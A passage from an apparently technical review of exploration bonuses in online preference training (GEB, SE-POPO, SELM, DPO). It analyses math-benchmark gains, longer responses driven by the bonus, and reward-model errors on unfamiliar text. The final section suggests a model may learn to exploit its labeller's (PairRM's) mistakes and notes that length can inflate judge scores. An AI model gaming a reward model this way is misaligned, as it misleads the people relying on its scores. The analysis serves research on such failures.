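| GEB, bonus arctanh(1 − π) | 92.80% | 64.59% | 29.38% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5 to 6 points is fewer than two problems. The OlympiadBench results are more convincing. The scores are consistent with a test of 675 problems, which would mean that the models trained with a bonus solved 46 to 54 more problems than the DPO model. However, the five-run repeats cover only the chat tests, so the variation between training runs on mathematics is unknown.

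The problems were hard for the model but not impossible. A problem that it solves in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of passing the filter. Every training pair needs a correct answer, so a problem contributes nothing until sampling has produced one. The gains therefore concern uncommon answers, not those with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

A bonus might help more here than on chat prompts for several reasons. Ordinary sampling usually produces a decent chat answer, so there is less to discover. On these problems, the first few samples often contain no correct answer, and a small increase in the probability of one can add many training pairs. If the model's success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rises from 8% to 15%. Wrong answers also give few hints about the right one, because the checker rejects nearly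 correct and hopeless solutions alike. Finally, the checker is as reliable on unusual solutions as on common ones, which may not be true of a reward model.

The choice of measure also affects the results, because pass@16 favors variety. A model that solves every problem one time in ten scores 81%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores only 50%, even though any single attempt is much more likely to succeed. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online training on mathematics tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers, so a bonus could raise pass@16 merely by slowing that down. In Li and colleagues' chat-trained models, accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.8 to 3.4 points higher than with DPO, which suggests that variety doesn't explain all of the gain, but those models had a different starting point and training set.

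Whether the gains grow with difficulty depends on how they are measured. In percentage points, they are larger on OlympiadBench and AIME than on MATH500. But the bonuses removed a larger share of DPO's failures on MATH500 (about 30%) than on OlympiadBench (16% to 19%) or AIME (7% to 8%). A direct test would be to also train on the 5,000 easier problems and check whether the advantage over DPO shrinks.

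This comparison did not include SELM, XPO or VPO. It shows that some bonuses can help on hard problems, but not that they help because of GEB's correction to the earlier theory.

### Longer responses

In the SE-POPO tests, both bonuses made answers longer. The table gives average lengths on AlpacaEval prompts, where the starting model's answers averaged 1,182.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
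|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,645 | 2,045 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 1,674 | 2,200 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 1,797 | 2,302 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO's answers were 9% longer than DPO's after the first round and 13% longer after the second. In the third round, with α set to zero, the difference fell to 4%. XPO's answers were 2%, 8% and 4% longer than DPO's in the same three rounds. The timing suggests that the bonus caused the extra length.

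This can happen because the loss uses a response's total log-probability, which includes the probability of stopping where the response ends. Lowering that total makes the model less likely to stop there, so it writes more. Every finished response has an ending, so this effect is the same throughout the data even though the words vary. If the chance of stopping after each paragraph falls from one half to one third, the average answer grows from two paragraphs to three.

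The full SE-POPO bonus might avoid this, because the SE-POPO group expects the part that the practical version drops to favour shorter answers.

Many judges prefer longer answers, so extra length can look like better quality. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score approximately corrects for this, but scores from the training reward model and MT-Bench do not. However, bonuses don't always make answers longer. In the last round, SELM's answers were 1% shorter than DPO's on Zephyr and 1% longer on Llama-3, so length can't explain SELM's gains. VPO's answers were almost exactly as long as DPO's. COPO's answers did get longer, but its bonus works differently. In the SE-POPO tests, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers, a much larger change than any bonus added.

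### Labels for unfamiliar text

A reward model is likely to make larger errors on kinds of response it wasn't trained on, and a novelty bonus is designed to give it more of these to score.

Suppose an ordinary answer is better than a novel one by 1 point of reward, and the labeller's scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar text and 1 on unfamiliar text. The labeller would then prefer the worse, novel answer 16% of the time. Between two familiar answers 1 point apart, it would make that mistake about once in 5,000 comparisons. If the error is systematic, such as overrating every dialogue, more labels of the same kind only reinforce it.

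The opposite error, underrating an excellent but unfamiliar answer, is harder to notice. The labeller's rating trains the model to avoid that answer, and the experiment then looks as if there had been no better answer to find.

The first problem may have occurred in Zhang and colleagues' tests of α. As α increased, SELM's responses shifted towards higher scores from PairRM, the model that also supplied the labels. But a large α was not very effective on AlpacaEval, which uses an independent judge. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher PairRM scores to exploration, but PairRM scores would also rise without a matching rise elsewhere if the model were learning to exploit PairRM's mistakes. They chose α by average reward on held-out prompts, which would not detect such exploitation if PairRM also supplied those rewards.

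GEB's results on Llama-3 show a similar mismatch. The bonus arctanh(1 − π) had the highest win rate of all the methods on held-out prompts, but it was the only one of the three GEB bonuses to score below DPO on AlpacaEval. Each method was run only once, so this could be due to chance.

The runs in the first table used models as labellers. Human raters might handle an unfamiliar format better, since they can read a dialogue about the colour of the sky and check whether the explanation is right. The runs also trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model may already write more of the good answers that a bonus is meant to uncover, which would reduce the gain on chat prompts. But the case for a bonus would be just as strong on problems that the larger model still rarely solves.
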